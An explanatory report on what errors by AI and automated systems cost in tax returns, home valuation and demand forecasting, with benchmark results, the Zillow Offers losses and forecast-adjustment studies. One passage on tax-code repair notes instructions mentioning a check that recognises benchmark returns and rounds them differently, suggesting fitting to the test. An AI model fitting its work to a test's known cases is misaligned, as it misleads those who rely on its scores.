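GPT-5's missed errors appear to cost almost nothing partly because Jurayj and colleagues assign no cost to smaller understatements. GPT-5's nine wrong answers in the single run cost $228 in total, but even one penalty would be at least $1,000 (20% of $5,000). The wrong answers therefore can't have triggered any penalties and must have been modest overpayments and understatements below the threshold.

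Somebody has to correct a wrong return, answer the letter and pay the interest. If that costs $450 for each wrong return, the one-run and two-run versions of GPT-5 cost the same, at about $56 per case. Above $450, the two-run version becomes cheaper. A few hours of an accountant's time would be enough to exceed that amount.

In the other direction, Jurayj and colleagues assume that the IRS charges the penalty on every substantial understatement. This is unrealistic, but weighting the penalty by the chance of detection would be worse, because it could make a system look good for understating everybody's tax. A trivial system that answers $0 in every case costs $16,227 on average, all of it in penalties. If the IRS caught one case in a hundred, the average would fall to $162 and the trivial system would beat the human expert. Even when the penalty is certain, the formula charges at most 20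 cents for each dollar of underpayment, compared with a full dollar for each dollar of overpayment.

The cases are also unusual. If penalties at 20% average $16,227, the households owe at least $81,000 each on average, and people with bills like that probably pay more than $270 for help. The $270 leaves out the 13 hours that the average taxpayer spends on filing, by the same IRS estimate, though someone who uses AI would still spend part of that time finding documents.

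Some of the costs come from answers that nobody would file. One version of Llama 3.3 made only 43 wrong answers, but they cost an average of $252,028 per case across the whole set, or $25 million in total. A rule that rejects any tax bill larger than the household's income would probably have removed most of that at no cost.

The calculation assumes that experts never make mistakes. If their errors cost even $30 per return, sending every case to a person would cost $300, slightly more than GPT-5's direct calculation. The comparison is too close to call anyway, because the 90% interval around GPT-5's $299 is plus or minus $288. The interval is this wide because a few large errors make up much of the total. The $15.78 result has a much narrower interval, about plus or minus $10, but it comes from the same 100 cases, and one more large mistake would change it greatly.

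Finally, the cases are easier than real ones because the dataset covers nine sections of the tax code, edited to remove ambiguity, and each description includes every relevant fact. The cheapest systems also need people to translate the law and example cases into Prolog beforehand, and the $15.78 doesn't include the cost of that work. Jurayj and colleagues warn against reading the paper as a recommendation to individual taxpayers. They also assume that using AI for a return isn't negligent in itself, which is a question for the IRS and the courts.

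### How many returns AI gets right

*Tax calculation* means turning a complete set of facts into a finished return. In July 2025, models were bad at it. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 51 fairly simple federal returns, with all the information already entered, and ran each model four times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81% of individual lines right but only 32% of returns. Bock and colleagues work for Column Tax, which sells conventional tax software and so benefits from this result, but they published the test returns, so anyone can repeat the test.

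Many of the wrong returns were only slightly wrong. The IRS requires people with taxable income below $100,000 to look up their tax in a printed table, but the models often applied the percentage rates instead. In one example, Claude Opus 4 calculated $2,789 when the table gives $2,792. Allowing each line to be off by up to $5 raised Gemini's score to 52%. Tax software has to get that $3 right, but it isn't worth paying a reviewer to look for it. The models also made more serious mistakes, such as errors in tax credits with complicated eligibility rules. A model could also get a return right in one run and wrong in the next.

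In October 2026, Han, Takashima and colleagues published newer results in *Law and Order*, mostly for the 2025 tax year. When GPT-6 calculated returns directly, it got 38% right without web search and 66% with it. Claude Opus 5.5 got 40% and 64%. Search probably helps because the 2025 forms have new rules, including deductions for tips and overtime. The new test differs from the 2025 one, so the rise from 32% to 66% is only a rough guide to progress.

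The models did far better when they wrote a program for the tax forms and a computer ran it. Han and colleagues had each model write a short function, in the programming language Lean, for every calculated box on 26 federal and state forms. They ran the code on returns with known answers and had the model fix the errors, for up to 20 rounds. Then they froze the code and ran it on separate returns from TaxCalcBench. They compared *ordinary debugging*, in which the model revises the program as a whole, with *box-by-box repair*, in which the system finds the box whose value is wrong and has the model rewrite that box's function.

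| Model | Direct calculation with web search | First draft of the code | After ordinary debugging | After box-by-box repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

The researchers' own method, box-by-box repair, did worse than ordinary debugging for the two Claude models. Testing the code seems to matter more than how it is repaired. Repair can also make the code worse. On the 2024 forms, GPT-6's first draft got every return right, but the debugged version got only 86% right.

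The 2024 scores fit the 51 test returns that Han and colleagues describe, but the 2025 scores don't. No whole number of returns out of 51 gives 66.0%, whereas 33 out of 50 does. The scores for code are all multiples of 2.5%, which fits 40 returns. So the 66% and the 100% probably come from test sets of different sizes. If the 40 returns are among the 50, GPT-6's direct calculation got at most 33 of those 40 right, or 82.5%. Code would still have an advantage, but it could be about half as large as it looks.

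Forty correct returns are also a small sample. By the formula for clean samples, the error rate could still be as high as 7.2% per return, and that assumes the 40 are a random selection of the returns the program will process. Han and colleagues say that the model was never given the test returns during repair, but their repair instructions mention a check that recognises TaxCalcBench returns and rounds their figures differently. The check wouldn't give away any answers, but it suggests that someone had fitted the rounding to the test.

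### Reviewing the program instead of the return

When a model calculates each return from scratch, one correct return is weak evidence that the next will be correct, so a reviewer has to check each one. A program always gives the same answer for the same facts, so a tax specialist can check the rule for a deduction once and rely on it for every return that uses it, until the law or the code changes. But a mistake in the rule affects all of those returns. GPT-5.5's program for 2024 had an error in the line that calculates refunds, and every return with a refund came out wrong.

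Reviewing the program turns a cost per return into a fixed cost. The programs for the 26 forms contain 1,019 functions that a model wrote. Suppose a specialist needs ten minutes to compare each one with the official instructions and costs $100 an hour. Reviewing them all would take about 170 hours and cost about $17,000. That is $42 per return for a practice with 400 clients, but 42 cents for a software company with 40,000. Most of the forms change every year, so some of this cost would recur.

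Test returns can't replace the specialist entirely. Tax rules contain many branches, such as a different limit for married couples, and a test return follows only the branches that apply to it. The returns Han and colleagues used for repair reached over 93% of the boxes but only 44% of the branches, and the final test reached about 73% of the branches. Errors in more than a quarter of the branches would therefore not affect the 100% score.

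Han and colleagues looked for such errors directly. They picked 50 functions at random from Claude Opus 5.5's code and tried to prove that each would always give the same result as the reference version. They succeeded for 43, and six of the other seven differed because of errors by Opus. In one, the code for a Virginia form looked for the label "SpouseDOB", but the real label ended in a colon, so the program failed to detect that a spouse was over 65. The couple lost an exemption and would have overpaid. The seventh difference was a mistake in the reference version, which used $400,000 for widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 given in the instructions.

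Software that encodes tax law correctly still gives wrong answers if the facts entered are wrong. In the cheapest system that Jurayj and colleagues tested, people had already translated the law into code, so GPT-5 only had to translate a short description of each household. It still got nine cases out of 100 wrong. *TaxLab*, a benchmark from the Columbia University research group DAPLab, is closer to real filing because the AI has to notice missing information and ask a simulated taxpayer for it. On 55 cases for the 2025 tax year, Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final outcome in 82%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score for getting every key field right, at 64%, but its error rate on medical and dental deductions was about five times its average.

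A practice with tested tax code can therefore stop checking the arithmetic on each return and check the facts entered instead. For the landlord's return, the reviewer would ask whether the £9,000 was really for a repair, because even a flawless program will deduct it if someone has entered it as one.

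## Property and asset valuation

A lender that accepts too high a valuation lends too much against the home, but it loses money only if the borrower stops paying and the home then sells for less than the debt. Most overvaluations therefore cost lenders nothing. But if a company buys homes at prices based on its own software, an overvaluation directly reduces its profit.

### How software prices a home

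An *automated valuation model* (AVM) estimates what a property would sell for, using records of other sales. Some AVMs calculate how much buyers have paid for each feature, such as floor area or a second bathroom, and add up these amounts. Others start with a few similar homes that sold recently and adjust their prices for the differences.

Neither method can use what the records leave out. In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) studied US companies that use automated valuation models (AVMs) to buy and resell homes. Recorded features, location and date explained over 80% of the variation in price in those companies' transactions, but only 68% in other sales. Some of the unexplained variation comes from things like a view or a neglected house next door, which the owner can see but a database rarely contains.

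Suppliers often attach a *forecast standard deviation* (FSD) to each value. In ICE's *Automated Valuation Models*, a supplier's guide, an FSD of 5 on a $100,000 home means a 68% chance that the actual value is between $95,000 and $105,000. ICE also gives a "confidence score", which is 100 minus the FSD. Unlike the confidence scores discussed so far, this one isn't a probability. If errors follow a bell curve, the scores mean this:

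| FSD | "Confidence score" | Chance of being within 10% | Chance of being more than 10% too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 95 | 95% | 2% |
| 8 | 92 | 79% | 11% |
| 15 | 85 | 50% | 25% |

Even a score of 85 means the valuation has about a 50% chance of being off by more than 10%. HouseCanary, another supplier, proposes roughly that score as the minimum for relying on an AVM. Its other conditions include at least five very similar homes that sold in the past year or are about to sell.

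A flyer from ValueCheck (2020) explains how one supplier calculates the FSD. The software values each comparable home using the other comparable sales and records how far the result is from the actual price. The spread of these errors is the basis for the FSD of the home being valued. This tests how well the model prices the comparable homes, so if the records give the wrong floor area for the home being valued, its valuation will be wrong but its FSD can still be small.

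The other common measure, PPE10, is the share of values within 10% of a benchmark, usually the sale price. Andrew Gadsden's *Technical Summary* reports a test of his own UK model on 147,239 homes in the second quarter of 2026:

| Price of home | Median error | Within 10% of the price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under £150,000 | 14.2% | 38% |
| £150,000–£300,000 | 8.1% | 59% |
| £300,000–£500,000 | 7.1% | 64% |
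| £500,000–£1 million | 8.2% | 58% |
| Over £1 million | 12.5% | 41% |

The model's percentage error is largest on the cheapest homes, but its error in pounds is largest on the most expensive ones. An error of 14.2% is at most about £21,000 on a home in the bottom price band, while an error of 12.5% is at least £125,000 on a home in the top band.

Microburbs' *How Accurate Are Automated Property Valuations Under $800K?* reports a much better result for Australia, with about 87% of valuations within 10% of the sale price. The test covered 182,517 homes sold between 2020 and 2025. Because it excluded homes above $800,000 and both suppliers evaluated their own models, the difference in results doesn't show which model is better.

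Clear Capital, which also sells AVMs, points out that PPE10 doesn't measure how far off the remaining values are. Those are the values that hurt a lender. In Gadsden's test, half of the values for semi-detached houses were within 8% of the price. If the errors had followed a single bell curve, about 9% of the values would have missed by more than 20%, but 16% did, probably because some houses are much harder to value than others. A lender that applies one average FSD to every house will therefore underestimate the chance of a large error.

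### When an appraisal pays for itself

The lender can instead order an *appraisal*, in which a licensed professional values the home, usually after visiting it. In the United States, an appraisal typically costs several hundred dollars. The examples below use $600. This figure and the other inputs are illustrative.

A lender's expected loss from an overvaluation is

> chance of a large overvaluation × chance of default × collateral shortfall

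The collateral shortfall is the extra amount the lender fails to recover because it lent against too high a value. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the automated valuation model (AVM) overvalues a home by $40,000, 2% of borrowers default, and the lender loses the full $40,000 when a borrower with an overvalued home defaults. The expected loss is $40 per loan, so the appraisal costs 15 times the most it could save on average.

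No single input is likely to close that gap. With the other two unchanged, the default rate would have to be 30%, the chance of an overvaluation 75%, or the shortfall $600,000. But several inputs can be worse at once, for example when a borrower with a poor credit record buys an unusual farmhouse:

| Loan | Chance of overvaluation | Shortfall | Default rate | Expected loss | Loss prevented if the appraiser catches 80% |
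| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary home, safe borrower | 5% | $40,000 | 2% | $40 | $32 |
| Ordinary home, risky borrower | 5% | $40,000 | 10% | $200 | $160 |
| Unusual home, safe borrower | 25% | $100,000 | 2% | $500 | $400 |
| Unusual home, risky borrower | 25% | $100,000 | 10% | $2,500 | $2,000 |

The $600 appraisal pays for itself only in the last row. In the third row, a cheaper check might pay for itself. If a $200 visit to record the home's condition exposes half of the overvaluations, it prevents $250 of losses.

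The size of the deposit also matters. If an AVM values a $360,000 home at $400,000, a lender that lends 80% of the valuation will lend $320,000. If the borrower defaults straight away and the home sells for $360,000, the lender recovers the full loan, leaving aside selling costs. If house prices fall by 20% before the sale, the home sells for $288,000 and the lender loses $32,000. With the right valuation, it would have lent $288,000 and lost nothing. The $40,000 error therefore costs the lender at most $32,000, and only after prices fall.

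The $40 estimate may be too low in another respect. Borrowers who owe more than their home is worth can't repay the loan by selling the home if they lose their job, so loans on overvalued homes probably default more often. The formula should use the default rate for those loans. If that rate is 6% instead of 2%, the expected loss triples to $120, which is still far less than the cost of the appraisal.

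In the United States, the borrower usually pays the appraisal fee, so a lender that drops the appraisal mainly saves its customer money and waiting time. This helps the lender win business.

### Why buyers end up with the overvalued homes

An AVM's average error can be zero across all the homes a company values but large across the homes it buys. Suppose three houses look identical in the records and the AVM values each at $300,000. One needs a new roof and is worth $270,000, one is worth $300,000, and one has a view that makes it worth $330,000. The company offers $291,000 for each, and each owner will accept up to $9,000 less than the home is worth for a quick sale. The owner of the house with the view refuses, so the company buys only the other two, paying $582,000 for houses worth $570,000.

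Across all three houses the errors cancel out, but the AVM overvalued the two that the company bought by $15,000 on average. The company hoped to earn $9,000 per house and instead lost $6,000. Economists call this *adverse selection*, and it happens here because the owners know about the roof and the view.

Competition between buyers has the same effect even if the sellers know nothing. If three companies value the same $300,000 home with independent bell-curve errors and an FSD of 5, the highest estimate will be about $12,700 too high on average. The company with that estimate will generally make the highest offer and buy the home.

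Buchak and colleagues found signs of adverse selection in real sales. *iBuyers*, companies that make near-instant offers through a website, bought no homes in the quarter of the market that is hardest to value from recorded features. Among the homes they did buy, they earned their lowest returns on those that were difficult to value. On average they paid 3.6% less than other buyers for similar homes, a discount of about $9,000, and earned a gross return of about 5%.

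That margin leaves little room for error. Tomasz Piskorski, one of the researchers, writes for Columbia Business School that in their model, a valuation error just above 5% of a home's value can attract so many problem homes that an iBuyer's market share collapses. By the bell-curve arithmetic above, an AVM with an FSD of 5 is off by more than 5% on about a third of homes.

A careful inspection before each offer would reduce the error, but the delay would remove the reason to sell to an iBuyer. In the researchers' model, a buyer with perfect information who takes as long as a traditional purchaser gets almost no business. The lost business can cost an iBuyer far more than the inspector's fee.

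### Zillow Offers

Zillow runs a US property website that publishes an AVM estimate, called the Zestimate, for over 100 million homes. In 2018 it started buying, renovating and reselling homes under the name Zillow Offers. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about 25% of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for homes in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter.

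Zillow Group overestimated prices when it bought the homes and later overestimated its losses. Its annual report gives a write-down of $407.9 million for all of 2021, compared with the $544 million or more that the November figures implied. The Real Deal's *Zillow reports $880M loss on failed home-flipping business* (2022) puts the average loss at about $25,000 per home sold, before interest.

Zillow's accounts only partly support the common view that an algorithm caused the large losses at Zillow Offers. The segment that contained Zillow Offers lost $881.5 million before tax in 2021, and the write-down on homes was less than half of that. The segment's loss was about $57,000 for each of the 15,436 homes sold, compared with about $60,000 per home in 2020. The comparison is rough because the pandemic led Zillow to stop buying for several months of 2020, but the business was clearly expensive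 to run before its well-known pricing mistakes.

The mistakes also had more to do with forecasting than with valuing homes. On that day's investor call, chief executive Rich Barton said the business depended on predicting prices three to six months ahead, according to a transcript of Zillow Group's remarks. Zillow had aimed to keep its result per home within 2% of breaking even. Instead, it made 5.8% in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. The second-quarter profit was also a forecasting error, but errors that produce a profit rarely lead to an investigation.

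Managers may have made the prices worse. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises the allegations of investors suing Zillow, who say the company launched "Project Ketchup" to catch up with its competitors. Under the project, purchasing managers allegedly raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. On a $360,000 offer, 7% is $25,200, about as much as the average loss per home. If the typical increase was close to the maximum, it could account for nearly all of that loss.

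These claims remain unproven, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that a judge has set the trial for September 2027. If the claims are true, people changed the AI's output and made it worse. According to the investors, pricing analysts had input on the offers even before the project, so Zillow never relied on automatic acceptance alone.

Delays added to the losses. The investors allege that Zillow cut what it paid contractors, who then turned down work, so unrenovated homes piled up. The annual report attributes the delays to capacity constraints and shortages of labour and supplies. Whatever the cause, pricing a home that takes eight months to sell requires an eight-month forecast, and the model was meant to forecast only three to six months ahead.

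Selection may also have contributed. Barton said only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. Some of the other 90% probably just wanted to know what their home was worth, but the owners of undervalued homes had the best reason to refuse.

The forecasts were wrong, and Zillow would have lost money on many homes even without Project Ketchup, but managers used those forecasts to decide how many homes to buy. Reviewing each valuation would have done little about the main problem, because an inspector can find a bad roof but can't predict local prices six months ahead. Comparing forecast and actual resale prices each week, and limiting purchases when they diverged, would have been cheaper and probably more useful.

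### Appraisers usually know the price

In the examples so far, the appraiser is accurate, but appraisers make mistakes too, and many of these go in the same direction. In a home purchase, the appraiser normally sees the contract, including the price. An appraisal below that price can stop the sale, so appraisers can face pressure, real or perceived, to reach it.

Appraised values cluster at or above the contract price. If appraisers made honest errors without knowing that price, a good share of their values should fall below it. In rural areas of the United States, where there are fewer similar sales to compare, more than a quarter of appraisals in one federal dataset exceeded the contract price by over 5%.

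PPE10, the share of valuations within 10% of the sale price, is useless for comparing appraisers with software because appraisers can see the contract price. An appraiser who copied that price would be within 10% every time but would never identify a buyer who was overpaying. Microburbs tested its automated valuation model without giving it the sale price.

It also changes the comparison for the riskiest loan in the table above, where the expected loss was $2,500. A $600 appraisal breaks even on that loan if the appraiser catches 24% of overvaluations. If appraisers who know the price catch only 20%, the appraisal costs more than it saves even there. A lender could raise the detection rate by hiding the price from the appraiser, at least for a sample of loans, and comparing the results.

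### Loans without an appraisal

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy a large share of US mortgages from lenders, don't always require an appraisal. Fannie Mae calls accepting a loan without one "value acceptance". American Banker's *Fannie, Freddie update reconsideration of value rules* reports that Fannie Mae dropped the older term, "appraisal waiver", because using both caused confusion.

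According to Fannie Mae's *Value Acceptance* (2026), in the version dated 3 June, the lender submits the loan to Fannie Mae's underwriting software, which may offer to accept the lender's value. The software generally needs an earlier appraisal of the same home. It won't use one that Fannie Mae's system flagged as too high or couldn't score. The offer can cover purchases and refinancing of single-unit homes, including flats, but not:

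- buildings with two to four units, manufactured homes or homes that nobody has built yet
- homes with a price or estimated value of $1 million or more
- sales in which the seller gives the buyer part of the home's value
- loans that a person underwrote instead of the software

Most of these exclusions make sense under the expected-loss formula. Few sales are comparable to a manufactured home, and a discounted sale within a family has no market price to check against. The $1 million limit fits Gadsden's result that dollar errors are largest on the most expensive homes.

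In early 2025, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac raised the maximum loan for a purchase without an appraisal from 80% to 90% of the home's value. With a 10% deposit instead of 20%, a smaller fall in prices is enough to turn an overvaluation into a loss.

The lender no longer bears most of that loss. Fannie Mae's *Property Valuation* explains that when a lender takes up the offer, Fannie Mae accepts the value and doesn't hold the lender responsible for it or for the property's condition. A lender that noticed damp in a house could skip the appraisal and leave Fannie Mae with the risk. The rules forbid this, and Fannie Mae may monitor lenders for it. A lender must also order an appraisal if it has information that calls for one.

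Another rule prevents lenders from discarding an appraisal if the value is too low. Forward Lending's *Fannie Mae Product Matrix* (2026), one lender's summary from September, requires staff to use any appraisal that anyone obtains for any reason.

Fannie Mae's *Value Acceptance + Property Data* (2025) offers a version of the $200 visit described earlier. Someone collects data on the inside and outside of the home before the loan closes, and no appraisal is needed. This should catch the leaking roof that an AVM would miss, but it won't show whether the whole street is overpriced.

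Default rates alone can't show whether skipping the appraisal makes a loan riskier. The software offers value acceptance mostly on homes that are easier to value and on applications that pass its credit checks, so these loans should default less often than others even if appraisals prevent many losses. A fairer test would be to order appraisals for a random sample of loans that qualify to go without one and count how many of the accepted values were too high.

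The United States also has a quality-control rule for AVMs, which six federal agencies adopted in 2024 and which took effect on 1 October 2025. It applies to lenders and other firms that use AVMs to value a borrower's main home for mortgage decisions, including decisions to waive an appraisal. These firms must have controls that give a high level of confidence in the estimates, prevent data manipulation and avoid conflicts of interest. They must also test random samples and comply with anti-discrimination law. The rule sets no maximum error, so two lenders could both comply while accepting very different FSDs.

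### Assets that rarely trade

Home valuations are fairly easy to check because similar homes sell every week. Shares in private companies, unusual derivatives and some bonds can go months without a sale, so banks and funds value them with models. Traders often run those models, and their bonuses may depend on the results.

*Independent price verification* means staff outside the trading desk check asset values against other evidence. EU rules require banks to do this at least monthly for assets they hold for trading. Banks can also check sooner, for example when a similar asset sells at a different price, when a value hasn't changed for weeks, or when a desk reports an unusually large gain.

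In a hypothetical case, a trader's model values a bond at $10 million. The checking team gets outside quotes of $9.4 million, $9.5 million and $9.9 million, which average $9.6 million. The bank allows a difference of 2%, or $200,000, so the $400,000 gap needs an explanation. The trader may be able to show that the quotes are out of date. If not, the team changes the value in the books to $9.6 million. If neither side has convincing evidence, the bank can keep the model's value and deduct an allowance for uncertainty. A committee independent of the trading desk usually decides disputes the two sides can't resolve.

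Quotes from three dealers are weaker evidence than they seem if all three use the same standard model. The team therefore also has to check the inputs, such as the assumed chance that the borrower defaults. It has to do the same for valuation spreadsheets built by AI.

Selection also affects these assets, because a desk that won an auction for a bond probably had one of the highest estimates of its value. Its model may therefore show a profit on the day it buys. International accounting rules generally require a bank to delay recording that profit if the model depends on inputs that nobody can observe in a market.

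## Financial forecasting

A retailer has to wait for its actual sales to find out how good a forecast was, while a bank can compare a disputed bond price with dealers' quotes the same afternoon.

### Mistakes and misses

A forecast can be wrong in two ways. A *mistake* is a fault in how the figure was produced, such as the wrong month, thousands read as single units, a refund with the wrong sign or a data feed that stopped updating. A reviewer can find a mistake the day the forecast is made. A *miss* is a gap between the forecast and the outcome, so it can't be seen until the outcome is known.

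A company should record AI errors separately from forecast misses. If it counts every miss as an AI error, its recorded error rate will be near 100% even when the forecasts are sound.

Mistakes in financial forecasts fit the break-even formula, with reviewers detecting them at rates like those for other plain errors. *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (Khaybullina, 2026) tested six small language models on invented earnings announcements. The models' accuracy on a check of whether they recognised the numbers ranged from 51.0% to 95.8%. In five of the six, the tone of uninformative commentary affected the forecast more than whether earnings had beaten expectations. A reviewer can spot a misread number but would struggle to notice the effect of tone. These models have fewer than eight billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about the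 much larger models that lead the accounting benchmarks.

### What a miss costs

A forecasting error costs money only if it changes a decision. If a company would lease the same warehouse whether it expected 1,000 sales or 1,200, it loses nothing by forecasting one instead of the other.

Suppose a retailer orders winter coats once a year. Each coat it is short costs £30 in lost profit, and each coat left over costs £10 after the clearance sale. It forecasts demand of 1,000 coats, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200.

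Adding one more coat to the order gains £30 if demand turns out to be higher than the order and loses £10 if it doesn't. The retailer should keep adding coats until the expected gain equals the expected loss. If c<sub>u</sub> is the cost of being one unit short and c<sub>o</sub> the cost of having one left over, the best order is the one at which

> chance that demand is no higher than the order = c<sub>u</sub> ÷ (c<sub>u</sub> + c<sub>o</sub>)

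For the coats, this is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%, and the order that covers demand 75% of the time is 1,135.

| Order | Average gap between order and demand | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 160 coats | £3,190 |
| 1,135 | 195 coats | £2,540 |
| 1,270 | 286 coats | £3,030 |

The order of 1,135 is further from actual demand on average than the order of 1,000, yet it costs £650 less, so a manager who judged the two by accuracy would choose the wrong one. Lokad (2023), which sells forecasting software, similarly recommends that companies reduce the money they lose from errors instead of pursuing accuracy.

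In the last row, the forecaster adds 135 coats for safety and the stock planner, who doesn't know this, adds another 135, so most of the saving disappears. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) therefore recommends estimating the most likely demand before allowing for the costs of shortage and surplus.

People find it hard to predict demand without letting the consequences of error influence their forecast. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, cite a survey in which 63.9% of forecasters considered under-forecasting more costly than over-forecasting. They also describe earlier experiments in which forecasters raised their figures when they saw a high target for keeping goods in stock, even though the researchers had told them to predict the most likely demand and paid them for accuracy. In their own experiment with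 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, high targets inflated forecasts more during sales promotions.

The coat example also shows how much a forecasting error adds to the retailer's expected loss. If the software leaves out a shop and the forecast drops by 200, the retailer orders 935 coats and its expected loss rises by about £1,470. A forecast that is 200 too high adds only about £960, because a surplus coat costs the retailer less than a missing one. If a £40 review would catch 80% of the errors that make the forecast 200 too low, it pays for itself when more than 3.4% of forecasts contain such an error.

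For misses, there is no error to catch. The reviewer changes the forecast, and the change either helps or doesn't:

> value of the review = expected loss before the change − expected loss after it − cost of the time

As long as the retailer orders the best amount, its expected loss is proportional to the standard deviation. If its managers know enough about a competitor's plans to reduce the standard deviation by 10%, the expected loss falls by £254. An hour's meeting of five managers at £60 an hour each costs £300, so it isn't worth holding for the coats alone. If they cover ten similar products in the hour, the meeting costs £30 per product and is well worth holding.

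### Forecast value added

Companies can use forecast value added (FVA) to measure whether such changes help. It compares accuracy before and after each step of the forecasting process. Gilliland, in *FVA*, likens this to a drug trial, because each step must be shown to do some good.

The comparison usually starts with a *naive forecast*, for example that next month's sales will equal this month's. In an illustrative case, the naive forecast is off by 30% on average and the software's by 22%. A planner's changes reduce the error to 20%, but a management meeting raises it to 23%. The software has therefore cut the error by eight percentage points and the planner by two, while the meeting has added three. Without the intermediate figures, the company would see only that its final forecast beats the naive one by seven points, and it might credit the managers for the improvement.

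The company therefore has to keep every version of the forecast. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales-forecasting system, recommends this. The versions must cover the same products and period, or comparing them means little. This is still much easier than measuring the detection rate for tax returns, because every forecast can eventually be checked against the actual outcome at no extra cost.

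The outcome is a less reliable check on a forecast when the forecast affects it. If a shop forecasts demand for 900 coats and orders that many, its sales records will make the forecast look perfect even if customers wanted 1,000. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study of people working with AI demand forecasts in which accuracy improved and waste fell, but so did total sales. Whether the business gained depends on how much a missed sale costs compared with a wasted product.

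A few months of results also prove little. In the comments on SAS's *First, do no harm* (2009), Gilliland warns that FVA based on a small number of forecasts could be entirely due to chance. If a planner's monthly changes are as likely to hurt the forecast as to help it, there is still about a 19% chance that they will improve it in at least eight months out of twelve.

Doherty (2024), who works for Lokad, adds that FVA can't show whether a change helped for the reason the planner gave. Someone who raises a forecast because of a promotion gets the credit even if a heatwave produced the sales. This limitation matters more if the company wants to teach others the planner's method than if it only wants to decide whether to keep holding the meeting.

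### Four companies that changed their forecasts

The best-known test of human changes to software forecasts is by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts from a national retailer and three manufacturers (of pharmaceuticals, food and household cleaning products), all based in Britain. At each company, software produced a forecast from past sales, and staff could change it. On average, the changes improved accuracy at the manufacturers but not at the retailer.

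Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, an earlier working paper on the same project, give a detailed breakdown. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts, and the retailer changed 14% of its weekly forecasts in one product group and 8% in another. The average percentage errors below cover only forecasts that somebody changed and leave out the most extreme cases:

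| Change | Naive forecast | Software | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturers raised it | 39.8% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers lowered it | 41.4% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer raised it | 27.6% | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer lowered it | 24.5% | 40.9% | 28.5% |

Lowering the forecast made it much more accurate, but raising it made it less accurate. When the manufacturers raised a forecast, they lost the software's entire advantage over the naive forecast. The last row shows why FVA needs a naive forecast. The retailer's reductions improved on the software's forecast, but repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than either.

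Optimism probably explains much of the difference. When the manufacturers raised the software's forecast, sales came in below the original figure over a third of the time. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that forecasters pick up the enthusiasm of their colleagues in sales and marketing.

The retailer's increases are easier to justify because its staff were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out. A high figure could therefore be sensible, for the same reason as the order of 1,135 coats. However, the staff had never worked out what risk of running out was acceptable, and they called the results "forecasts", so other managers could easily misread them.

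Percentage error also exaggerates the harm from raising forecasts. A company that forecasts 30 sales and makes 10 has an error of 200%, while one that forecasts 10 and makes 30 has an error of only 67%, although both are off by 20 units. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts*, advise against percentage errors for this kind of data, partly because products with very low sales distort the average. Medians are less sensitive to this distortion. The manufacturers' increases cut the median error slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%, but their reductions still helped more. The count of changes in the wrong direction doesn't depend on percentages, so the optimism looks real even if the amount of harm it causes is uncertain.

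Fildes and Goodwin report that the manufacturers' changes to the software's forecasts reduced the average error by 3.6 points, and that a ban on increases would have led to a reduction of over 20 points. The second figure seems too high, because the working paper's numbers show a 20-point gain only on the forecasts that staff lowered, which were fewer than half of those they changed. Under a ban, the forecasts that staff raised would have stayed at the software's figure, with no gain. The average improvement across all the changed forecasts would have been about nine points.

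### Should small changes be banned?

In the 2009 article, larger changes to forecasts tended to improve accuracy more, and smaller ones often reduced it. Fildes and Goodwin think people need a good reason to risk a big change, but often make small ones just to show that they are doing their job. A consultant also told them that people in meetings change more of the forecasts they discuss early, before everyone gets tired.

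The obvious remedy is a minimum size for changes, but it worked badly when Fildes and colleagues tried it in the working paper. They set aside about a fifth of the data and calculated what would have happened if the companies had blocked the smallest half of the changes:

| Average error | Manufacturers, raised | Manufacturers, lowered | Retailer, raised | Retailer, lowered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
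| Software alone | 32.3% | 52.6% | 30.3% | 35.2% |
| All changes allowed | 42.5% | 29.8% | 47.7% | 23.6% |
| Smallest half blocked | 45.1% | 36.0% | 47.3% | 27.0% |
| Changes corrected by a formula | 32.9% | 28.6% | 27.4% | 18.9% |

Blocking small changes made the average error worse in three of the four groups. Measured by the median error, it helped with increases but not with reductions. Small reductions were usually in the right direction (63% of the manufacturers' and 77% of the retailer's), compared with 55% and 36% of small increases. If a company wants a minimum size for changes, it should probably apply it only to increases.

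The formula in the last row did better. It estimates from past results how much weight to give the software's figure and the human change, so it shrinks the changes of a team that is usually too optimistic. Fildes and colleagues worry that forecasters might put in less effort if they knew about the correction, or exaggerate their changes to get around it.

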